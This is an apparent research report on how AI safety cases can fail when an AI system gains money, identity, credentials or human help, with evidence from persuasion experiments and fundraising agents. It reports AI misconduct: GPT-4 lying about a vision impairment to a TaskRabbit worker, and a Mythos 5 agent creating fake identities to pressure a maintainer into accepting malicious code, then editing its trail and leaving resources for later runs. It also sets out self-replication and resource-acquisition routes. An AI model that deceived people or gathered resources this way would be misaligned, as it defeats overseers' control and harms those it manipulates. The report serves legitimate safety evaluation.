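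With the stronger wording, the gift of the account makes the claims false, because the system received money without already having an identity. With either wording, the developer can no longer conclude that the system will have neither money nor an identity.

The circle was sound because the system started with neither resource and nothing outside the circle could supply one. In the 1993 version of the example, Abadi and Lamport note that the combined system has no inputs, so its behaviour does not depend on its surroundings. A system with inputs needs a further assumption about what will come in. An AI system that talks to people has inputs, and these may include money. If one person pays the fee for the identity check, the system can get an identity and use it to get more money, so the circle no longer keeps either resource out.

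Stark's own rule requires every circle of mutual dependence to contain at least one condition that holds whether or not the others do. The developer could fix the problem by showing, for example, that the system has no way to receive or direct money, with or without an identity.

Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* proves that compositional rules for circular claims cannot both avoid every false conclusion and reach every true one. A set of circular claims may therefore be safe even if a sound rule fails to prove that it is.

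### Attack graphs

Security analysts have been computing reachable sets for decades, for intruders rather than AI systems. They use attack graphs, which map the ways an intruder could combine individual weaknesses in a computer network. For each possible step, the graph records what the intruder must already have and what the intruder gains. In *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*, Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2019) credit the first attack graphs to Phillips and Swiler (1998).

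*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) describes a tool that follows nearly the same procedure as the four-claim example. Scanners collect facts about the network, such as which programs run on which machine. The tool then applies rules to those facts, adds what the intruder could gain to the facts, and applies the rules again.

In the example, the intruder breaks into a public web server through a known flaw. The web server has permission to use a file server inside the company, so the intruder can alter a program stored there. A workstation loads its programs from the file server, and when an employee runs the altered program, the intruder gets control of the workstation. The attack uses no flaw in the workstation itself, so an administrator who examined only that machine could easily have called it secure. The last step also depends on a person,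 but the intruder only has to wait for the employee to run the program and doesn't have to persuade them.

Much of the value of attack graphs is speed. An earlier tool by Sheyner and colleagues tracked every possible state of the network. When Ou and colleagues tried it on 10 machines with five weaknesses each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million connections. Their own tool handled 1,000 machines, all connected to one another, on an ordinary computer of the time.

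It could do so partly because of the monotonicity assumption, which Ou and colleagues credit to Ammann and colleagues. Under this assumption, an intruder never loses a privilege, so an analyst needs only one growing list of the privileges gained so far. With 50 possible privileges, the list can grow at most 50 times. If the intruder could also lose privileges, the analyst might have to consider every combination, and 50 privileges have more than a quadrillion combinations.

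Attack graphs also let a defender test repairs before making them. Speicher and colleagues model a defender who chooses fixes within a budget and an attacker who then plans the best attack on the repaired network. Their program looks for the fixes that minimize the attacker's chance of success. An AI developer could similarly remove one step from the list, for instance by requiring two employees to approve every new account, and recompute the reachable set.

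Attack graphs can also contain cycles. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) analyses a small company's network, with a web server, a database server and workstations, and finds a cycle that the monotonicity assumption does not remove. The cycle makes probabilities harder to calculate, but not the reachable set, because the procedure adds each item only after its requirements are met.

A developer who borrowed a standard attack graph would often get one that omits persuasion. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) leaves out social engineering and insider attacks, and describes its simplifying assumptions as common in the field. The omission is understandable, because a scanner can list the programs on a server but not the employees who would give their password to a friendly caller. In *Analysis of Social Engineering Threats with Attack Graphs*, Krautsevich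 and Yautsiukhin (2014) had already proposed including social engineering alongside technical flaws, noting that it is cheap, needs no advanced tools and is open to anyone. Such a step has almost no requirements in an attack graph, much like talking someone into helping.

The 2015 analysis also assumes that an attacker's chance of success stays constant throughout an attack, and that success against one machine does not change the chance of success against another. Those assumptions suit software flaws better than people. Someone who has done the system one favour may find it easier to do a second, and someone who has been tricked may warn colleagues.

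### When resources run out

An AI system can lose resources it has gained. It may spend its money, a bank may close its account, or a helper may become suspicious and stop answering. The monotonicity assumption fits money badly, though it fits some resources fairly well, such as a password that nobody ever changes.

Suppose a helper gives the system $100. The identity check and the smallest amount of compute on sale cost $60 each, so the system can afford either one but not both. The reachable-set procedure would include both, because it records only whether the system has money and doesn't subtract the price of the identity check.

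Spera's method has the same limitation, since a capability stays available once the system has it. Spera contrasts this with Petri nets, an older kind of model in which a step can use up what it requires. A Petri net could represent the $100 as a hundred tokens and remove 60 when the system paid for the check. A developer who prefers the simpler procedure can refine it by listing $100 and $10,000 as separate resources, because a claim may hold when the system has $100 but fail when it has $10,000.

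Losing a resource matters less if the system needed it only once. If the system needed the helper only to pass the identity check, it can continue after the helper has a change of heart. But if the identity is in the helper's name, the helper may be able to cancel it, and the system may then lose the bank account and rented servers too. The servers also require monthly payments. An evaluator should therefore ask what the system needs to keep a resource as well as to get it.

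Failed attempts can also set an attacker back. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, an attack on a web server succeeds with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49, and crashes the server with probability 0.01. A crash hurts the attacker, who needs the server running. Persuasion carries a similar risk, since a clumsy request may lead an engineer to report the system to its developer. An analyst who assumes monotonicity cannot represent such setbacks. Speicher and colleagues say that the assumption greatly simplifies the analysis but limits what a model can express, especially a model that includes probabilities.

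They add that researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI from which their method comes, use the version without losses as a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer helps them estimate how far away the goal is in the harder one. A relaxation can support inability claims in a similar way. If a system could not get compute even without ever spending or losing anything, it could not get compute with losses either. Ignoring losses can make success look easier than it is, so the assumption is cautious when a developer wants to show that something is out of reach, but not when someone wants to show that a system would succeed.

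Ou and colleagues defend the assumption more strongly. They found that almost all attacks result from how the network is set up, and that an analyst can often ignore a temporary loss along the way. Ignoring the loss is plausible for a crashed program, which someone will restart, but less plausible for a helper who has found out that the system was lying.

### How the idea developed

The idea that an AI system could use one ability to gain others predates today's language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on "cognitive superpowers". A 2020 chapter summary quotes Bostrom as saying that other intellectual abilities are within such a system's "indirect reach", because it can develop the ones it lacks.

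According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom listed six superpowers that might matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the system escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Hacking would let it steal hardware and money, and economic productivity would let it earn money. As an example of one skill producing another, the guide describes a system that uses its skill at AI research to give itself social skills.

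The same guide's discussion notes include the reverse route, from social skills to the other abilities, as a comment on Bostrom rather than his own argument. A system with a superpower for social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help improve it. According to the notes, a system with plenty of money might do the same with only human-level persuasion, and it could get the money by hacking or by honest business.

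That last suggestion comes closest to the four-claim example. Bostrom defined the superpowers relative to other agents, so a system has one only if it is far better than those around it. But the system in the example needs to persuade only one person, which many ordinary people can do. It also gains things that people already have, such as an identity and a bank account, without needing to improve its own skills.

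By 2023 the idea had reached the people who test AI systems. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once and called for research into which combinations are the worst. They also noted that a system need not have every capability itself, because a user may supply one, or the system may hand part of the work to other people or AI systems. They list persuasion and self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread and run copies of itself) as separate dangerous capabilities. Yet their description of self-proliferation includes escaping with the help of a corrupted engineer, as well as earning money and spending it on cloud computing. A model could therefore do well on a technical test of self-proliferation through its computer skills, or self-proliferate in practice by persuading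 engineers to help it.

Safety cases can account for some of these combinations. Clymer and colleagues divide a large AI deployment into subsystems, such as a model together with the filter that checks its answers. The developer first asks what each subsystem could do without meaningful help from the others, then looks for harm their interactions could cause. The four-claim example, though, has only one AI system, and the interaction is between the things it lacks. An unconditional inability claim does cover this case, because if the system could realistically find a trusted helper, the developer has to show that it would be harmless with one.

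## Persuading people to give money

To raise money by persuasion, an AI system has to reach people, get some of them to talk to it, and get some of those to give. Each conversation costs something to run, and a payment company may block or reverse part of what people send. Suppose the system reaches N people, a share e of them engage, a share g of those give, and the average gift is m. If each conversation costs c, and blocked or reversed payments take away a share b of the gifts, the system keeps

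N × e × (g × m × (1 − b) − c).

One weak stage can ruin the result, because most of these terms multiply. In an invented example, a system emails a million people and 1% reply. Of those, 5% give $20, payment companies block half the money, and each conversation costs 10 cents. The system keeps $4,000. If only 0.1% reply, it keeps $400.

Experiments mostly measure g × m, the average gift per conversation, because the researchers handle the payments and recruit people who have already agreed to engage. We learn more about the other terms from cases outside the laboratory, but in most of them people helped the AI system, so its own contribution is harder to judge.

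### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which AISI supported, reports the largest experiments. Its four studies ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The first three studies measured attitudes and the fourth measured donations.

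In the attitude studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

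The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters. The last column shows how many more points each group moved people than the control conversation did.

| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Base pay per hour | Attitude shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research | £12 | 4.7 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 |
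| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the topics | £140 | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | £30 | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | £30 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructed to persuade by providing information | n/a | About 13 |

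The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the topics, the best of them could win £1,000, and they earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average rose by one point, which could be chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the average for AI.

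The advantage came largely from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

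That matters for resources because the participants earned about £12 an hour to take part, while a stranger who gets a 294-word message from an AI agent has no reason to finish it.

### From opinions to donations

Changing people's attitudes doesn't necessarily lead them to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work on petitions and small donations, which found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated. In their fourth study, they therefore gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children.

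The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The AI spoke with 1,528 people, the canvassers spoke with 1,019, and 341 had the control conversation.

Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6).

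Compared with the canvassers, Claude increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pence. Since nobody could give more than £1, the extra donors can account for at most 6 pence of the 14.7-pence lead. On these estimates, more than half of the lead came from larger gifts.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among attitude-study participants who responded, the AI effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

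The decay matters less for a single gift than for continuing support. Donors who lose enthusiasm don't usually ask for their money back, so a system that needs only one payment may already have what it needs. But a system that rents servers by the month would have to keep persuading people, and there is no evidence here that a ten-minute conversation leads people to keep giving.

### Written appeals

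Persuading people to give may not require conversation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested short written appeals in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six posts of up to 280 characters for six cancer charities, then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. In the first experiment, students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the rest. In the second, members of the public did, and they could win $10 for one of the best appeals.

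In the first experiment, the AI posts received an average of 14.2% of the bonus each, and the human posts received 12.7%. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The larger difference is worth less than a third of a cent per post. Tailoring the posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion increased donations in the second experiment but not in the first.

These results show which appeals do best when six compete for the same ten cents, but they can't show how much giving the appeals caused, because every participant received at least one. Still, a post costs an AI system almost nothing to write and can reach a million people, so even a tiny average gift might add up if enough people saw the post.

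### Paying for a day of AI use

How much money an AI system needs depends on what it would do with it. One yardstick is the cost of serious AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

*An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) uses an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which makes $2,400 equal to £1,791. At Claude's 21.3 pence per conversation, it would take roughly 8,400 conversations to pay for one day, with a confidence interval of 6,900 to 10,800. At the canvassers' rate, it would take about 27,100.

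An AI system can hold many conversations at once. If each took ten minutes, the typical length in the donation study, the system would need to hold about 58 at all times. Each one would also have to cost well below 28.5 cents to run, or the system would spend most of what it raised.

Finding 8,400 willing people every day is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2 for ten minutes, which is over nine times the extra donation per person. A system that had to pay people at that rate for their attention would spend about $22,500 a day to raise $2,400.

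There are other reasons to treat the calculation as only illustrative. Participants gave from a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than savings, and no bank had to approve the payment. The money also went to a famous charity, and people might be far less generous to an unknown AI agent raising money to rent servers.

The bonus capped every gift at £1, which biases the study's result in the other direction. AppcoUK's own campaign for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of £36.50 each. At that rate, 49 donors would pay for the day. But the campaign raised only about $430 a day over seven years, less than a fifth of the yardstick, even with professional staff and a trusted charity's name.

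### Fundraising by AI agents

AI agents have also tried to raise money from the public. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first project of the AI Village, in which four agents, each with its own computer, shared a chat room with human visitors. The organisers told them to raise as much as they could for charity. Over 30 days in spring 2025, running about two hours a day, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Their final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, listed 17 supporters for the first charity and 9 for the second, and gave the total as 28.3% of the $7,000 goal.

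The agents chose the first charity, created its donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It also drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up an address to send it to, before a person pointed out the mistake. Reddit suspended another agent for being a bot. The organisers replaced weaker models, moderated the chat, and urged the agents to stop spending time on progress reports. The public could watch the experiment, and some visitors may have given because they enjoyed it.

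The money went to the charities through a donation site, so the agents never had any of it to spend. The case shows that people will give to a good cause when an AI agent asks, but a gift to the agent itself would be stronger evidence that persuasion can supply an agent with resources.

In 2026, newer models ran a second campaign, for Doctors Without Borders, and raised less. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* gives the total as $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the first year's result. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.) The goal on the AI Village donation page was $5,000. The agents built a 29-page website, made videos and games, and published a poem, but few people who saw the campaign gave.

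The organisers limited how many people the newer models could reach (N in the formula), so the result doesn't show that these models were less persuasive. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the agents, mentions a strict rule from the human administrators against unsolicited outreach. The agents had to request approval, and approvals came slowly. Human help still mattered in the second campaign. GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until a supporter told it that it could. The same supporter reported broken links and a misleading thank-you generator.

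Agents that approach strangers for their own benefit seem to do worse. Over six weeks in summer 2026, the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails from agents on a platform called iLands, most of them offering articles or odd services for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent named Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child and who was trying to earn its first $20. Yun wrote that its service had received no orders in 26 days and that it needed work to survive because every action drained its budget.

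The agents apparently wrote these appeals themselves, but they needed money because PawLogic, the company behind iLands, designed the platform as an economy in which agents work and trade. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches*, nobody scripted the agents' more complex social behaviour, such as spending their own tokens to light virtual candles in solidarity with an agent that had run out. Still, Yun's story does little to show that begging works. Yun openly identified itself as an AI, used a plea that many people would find manipulative, and by its own account had earned nothing from outside the platform.

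Another agent reported trouble with the payment stage. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from a self-described Claude agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It wrote that identity checks had never stopped it, because other barriers came first. Websites blocked it with captchas (tests meant to keep out bots) or rejected its internet address. Payment services such as Stripe and PayPal would have held any money for two days, past its deadline. A market for AI workers let it join without an identity check, but the only task that paid quickly enough required a $13.27 stake for a chance at $10.50.

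Schneier conceded that a person might have been pretending to be the agent. If the account is accurate, a missing identity may be less of an obstacle than developers expect, while slow payments and a lack of starting money may be more of one. An agent with a month instead of a day could wait for the payment to clear.

AI has raised larger sums when an institution supplied the donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) describes an AI fundraiser with a video avatar that contacted donors by text and email and told them it was an AI. It helped bring in $2 million for 50 institutions in less than a year, an average of $40,000 each. It is unclear how much of this was due to human fundraisers. Colleges and universities also already have lists of donors, a reputation and a way to accept payment, so this system began with most of what Yun lacked.

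### The gift to Truth Terminal

In the summer of 2024, Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, an AI account that posted jokes and musings on X. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, had built the account on Meta's Llama model. Helm, a reporter for The Information, writes that it had only a few dozen followers at first, and that Andreessen began following it seemingly out of nowhere.

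The account posted that it was discussing with the investor Andreessen whether he might buy it and set it free. Andreessen asked if a grant would do instead. According to the Daily Dot, the account replied with a list that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen then sent 0.866 bitcoin.

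The payment is well established. Horowitz and Andreessen confirm it in *Truth Terminal* (2024), on their firm's website, and International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey also confirmed it.

The AI system's share of the credit is less certain. The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey told Walker that it could not publish anything without Ayrey's input. When an answer was unacceptable, Ayrey prompted for more and tried to select the one that best represented the model's intent. He similarly described choosing among branches of the model's output in an interview with Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

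Ayrey also says that Andreessen contacted him privately before paying, to check that the account was autonomous. If so, a human vouched for the system while Andreessen was deciding whether to pay. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot or Ayrey controlled the wallet, and Helm describes the gift as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's project. The case is therefore good evidence that an AI system with a willing human helper can attract a large gift, but weak evidence that a system could do so alone. In the four-claim example, the system also found a helper before it got any money.

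Much larger sums followed. In October 2024 an anonymous account created a joke cryptocurrency based on Truth Terminal's posts. Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin, got a consistent yes, and approved a post endorsing it. Traders sent coins to Ayrey and the bot. Walker puts the peak value of the holdings at about $50 million in one passage and more than $66 million in another.

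Investors often give such coins to public figures, hoping that publicity will raise the price, and the price can collapse if a large holder sells. The holdings may therefore have been worth far less in cash than their quoted value, but even 1% of $50 million would pay for about 200 days of AI use at OpenAI's median rate.

### Small sums and wealthy donors

A reasonable objection is that most of these amounts are too small to matter and the requests are easy to notice. The first AI Village campaign raised less in 30 days than one day would cost in the calculation above. A little over a dozen emails from iLands agents were enough to produce a news story. Simon Willison recounts that when an AI Village agent sent a programmer an unsolicited email of thanks for past work, without asking for money, the angry response soon spread to several technology forums. A system trying to hold 8,400 conversations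 a day would leave plenty of evidence for its developer to find.

The reply is that a system may need only one wealthy donor.

| Fundraiser | Average gift | What $2,400 would require |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in the donation study | 21.3 pence per conversation | About 8,400 conversations |
| AI Village, 2026 | $30 per donor | 80 donors |
| AI Village, 2025 | $76 per supporter | 32 supporters |
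| Truth Terminal | $50,000 from one donor | One gift, which would pay for almost 21 days |

At the rate Claude raised money in the experiment, it would take about 175,000 conversations to raise the $50,000 that Andreessen gave Truth Terminal. A system that asked only for gifts of that size would match Claude's average per attempt if it succeeded once in 175,000 attempts. Truth Terminal made its request in public, and the attention did not stop it but helped bring in more money.

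The success rate is unknown, however. Truth Terminal is famous because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the AI accounts that asked rich people for money and got no answer. Andreessen also approached the account first, and had an unusual interest in AI. Another system may not find a donor like him, but its developer can't rule it out, especially if thousands of copies of the system are in use.

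The evidence is strongest against claims that assume a system has no money at all. Agents with obvious limitations got strangers to give tens of dollars each, though only to charities. A claim that a system could not raise $50,000 is more plausible, but it depends on such donors being rare and on nobody helping the system. Developers should therefore say how much money a claim assumes the system cannot get, and how long the system would need that money.

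Blocking payments to the system would only partly help. Receiving Bitcoin doesn't require a bank account, and a donor who likes a project can pay its cloud computing bill directly, without sending the system any money.

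## Persuading people to give work, credentials and access

People can give an AI system more than money. They can do work for it, lend it a name or a password, or let it into a building or a computer network. Shevlane and colleagues write that a model can sometimes get a capability it lacks from its user or have it "outsourced to other humans (e.g. crowdworkers) or AI systems".

Shevlane and colleagues leave open how often such outsourcing works, and their only example of outside help from people is crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. They also discuss outsourcing only capabilities, although people can lend things that no amount of skill would produce, such as a legal identity. Elsewhere they do allow for human help, and their description of weapons acquisition includes a model that could assemble a bioweapon "with human assistance".

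### What people can lend

Six kinds of loan matter most for conditional inability claims. The claims in the table are invented examples.

| What a person lends | Conditional claim that it weakens | Check that stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | The system could not rent a laboratory, because it cannot sign a contract. | Identity checks by landlords, employers and suppliers |
| Bank account | The system could not pay for servers, because no bank would take it as a customer. | The bank's checks on its customers and their payments |
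| Login | The system could not read a company's designs, because it has no password. | A second proof of identity, and alerts about unusual use |
| Physical presence | The system could not collect a parcel, because it has no body. | Staff who ask for papers, and the helper's own suspicion |
| Specialist skill | The system could not grow a virus, because it fails the hardest laboratory step. | Licences, supervision and the specialist's conscience |
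| Recommendation | The system could not get a sensitive role, because nobody would vouch for it. | References, and independent review of its work |

The first two rows depend on law. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) says that an AI agent has no legal identity, so any contract it makes must belong to somebody else, such as its developer or the company that owns the account. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security when AI agents buy and sell, the rules requiring banks to identify their customers are based on the assumption that those customers are human. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines whether an agent could pay for its own operation, therefore predicts that such agents will depend on cryptocurrency and on computing providers that accept it.

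A developer can say with some confidence that an AI system has no bank account in its own name, but ruling out its use of someone else's account is much harder. A business owner who connects an agent to the company's payment card lets it use the company's account, and the bank may never learn that the agent exists.

For the other rows, the main obstacle is often one person's judgement. A technician who carries out a single step of an experiment may not know what the step is for. A virologist would be more likely to recognise a dangerous request, so specialist help is harder to get than manual help. A recommendation can do the most lasting damage, because it changes how other people treat the AI system. Once a respected engineer vouches for the system, colleagues may stop checking what it does.

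### From job application to internal permissions

An applicant who persuades one employer to hire them can gain several of these resources at once. The employer pays a salary, issues a login, opens internal systems and introduces the newcomer to colleagues who usually assume good faith.

The best evidence comes from North Korea, whose government places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false, stolen or borrowed names. The applicants are people, but some depend heavily on AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how operators used its model Claude at each stage. They used it to invent work histories and tailor their CVs to job advertisements. Interview preparation made up 10% of the activity, and they also used Claude during coding tests.

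An employer then checks the applicant's identity, and the workers needed other people to get past this check. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports that one scheme used 68 stolen identities at 309 American businesses and two international ones. The workers turn to collaborators in the United States because of companies' hiring controls, according to the same source. Another scheme, described in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, used the identities of at least 80 Americans at more than 100 companies. A Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities, according to the Justice Department.

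A company usually sends a new hire a laptop. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* describes two men, in Tennessee and New York, who kept the workers' laptops at home so that employers believed the workers lived there. This gave the workers a physical presence. Each man was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

Anthropic found that about 80% of the operators' use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. Most of this use was for programming, but they also asked for help with emails, office customs and the meaning of an emoticon.

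Employers were satisfied enough with the work to pay for it. The Arizona scheme brought in about $55,000 per defrauded business, and the scheme with 80 identities roughly $50,000 per company. The average victim thus paid about as much as Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal, but had no unusual interest in AI and didn't know where the money went.

The last stage is gaining internal permissions. The Justice Department reports that North Korean workers have copied companies' private data and used it for extortion. Someone who takes a job for the salary can therefore gain access as well, and an employer that looks only at the quality of the work may not notice.

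Anthropic judged that the operators it observed could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude, whereas the IRS describes North Korea's workers as highly skilled. Both may be right about different people, because Anthropic sees only what its users ask, and skilled workers have less reason to ask for help. But if Anthropic is right about even some of them, an AI system was already supplying most of the skill that employers were paying for in 2025. The people supplied a name, an address and somewhere to receive the pay. A claim that an AI system could not hold a remote job now depends more on whether it can get those things than on its skill.

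### Criminals who direct AI systems

In the North Korean cases, people wanted the jobs and AI helped them. In operations that Anthropic investigated later, AI did more of the work, still for human criminals. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

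An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia automated much of its phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to get people to give up access. A person decided whom to manipulate and why, but AI workflows prepared and sent the messages and watched for successes. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. A related campaign took mail records from at least eight organisations.

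Attackers can also steal credentials. In another case, they stole a company's key to a commercial AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, with someone else paying for the compute. One attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims for reporting security flaws, apparently by making the work look honest.

These cases are most relevant to claims about what users could do. A developer who argues that an amateur could not run a phishing campaign for lack of staff should expect the model to do the staff's work. The cases are weaker evidence about what a system would do unprompted, because each began with a person's decision, but they do show that some of the necessary abilities exist.

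### Systems that act on their own

The most famous early test dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined whether the model could gather resources. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a captcha. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the captcha.

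People helped GPT-4 a good deal. It had no browsing tool, so a researcher operated the browser on its instructions, and the testers prompted it along the way. The episode showed that GPT-4 could write a lie that one worker believed, but not that it could find and hire somebody unaided. It is also weak evidence about today's far more capable agents.

AISI later built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

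The average combines stages with different results. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and keep their access to it. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. For example, a system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time.

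Those scores are more than a year old, and models have improved quickly since, so they are weak evidence for an inability claim about a current model. They also leave out human help. An engineer who agreed to keep a server running for a model would be handling the stage where 2025 models were weakest.

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get help from a real person without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

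In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the change.

The agent could create its own accounts, but it needed a project maintainer to accept its code. A claim that no maintainer would do so without review would have held in this case. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

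A system assumed to start with nothing may have access to resources left by earlier runs. One agent left instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for using accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. A developer who assesses each run separately would miss these resources.

AISI had made the incident easier by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and not telling the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also cannot yet say when the agent understood that the people were real. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. It is better evidence of their ability, because an agent planned and carried out a social engineering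 campaign that nobody had asked for, even though the campaign failed.

### Hiring people online

An agent with money can also pay for help openly. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people paid tasks through a software connection. The site advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

Agents may account for only a small part of its business. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings two weeks after the launch and found that 99 had come through software channels. One account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. But people can use the same channels, so Mehta and Deshkumar could not establish that any agent had acted independently.

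*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from late May, of which 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 account names, and nobody had verified the labels. In February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 listings as human, including every one that was submitted through software. The labels therefore don't show how many agents are hiring.

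It can be confusing for a worker to tell whether an AI or a person hired them. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human* that someone earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The artist Peter Weiler had posted the task as part of an art project. The founder of the site he used told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

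Willing workers seem easy to find. The typical February listing offered $25 per worker and drew 29 applications. But requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the places, and by the end of May they had cancelled more than half of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample. One of the February researchers applied for a small task, completed it and was never accepted or paid. The site is better evidence that strangers will apply to work for an unseen requester than that agents can get a job done through them.

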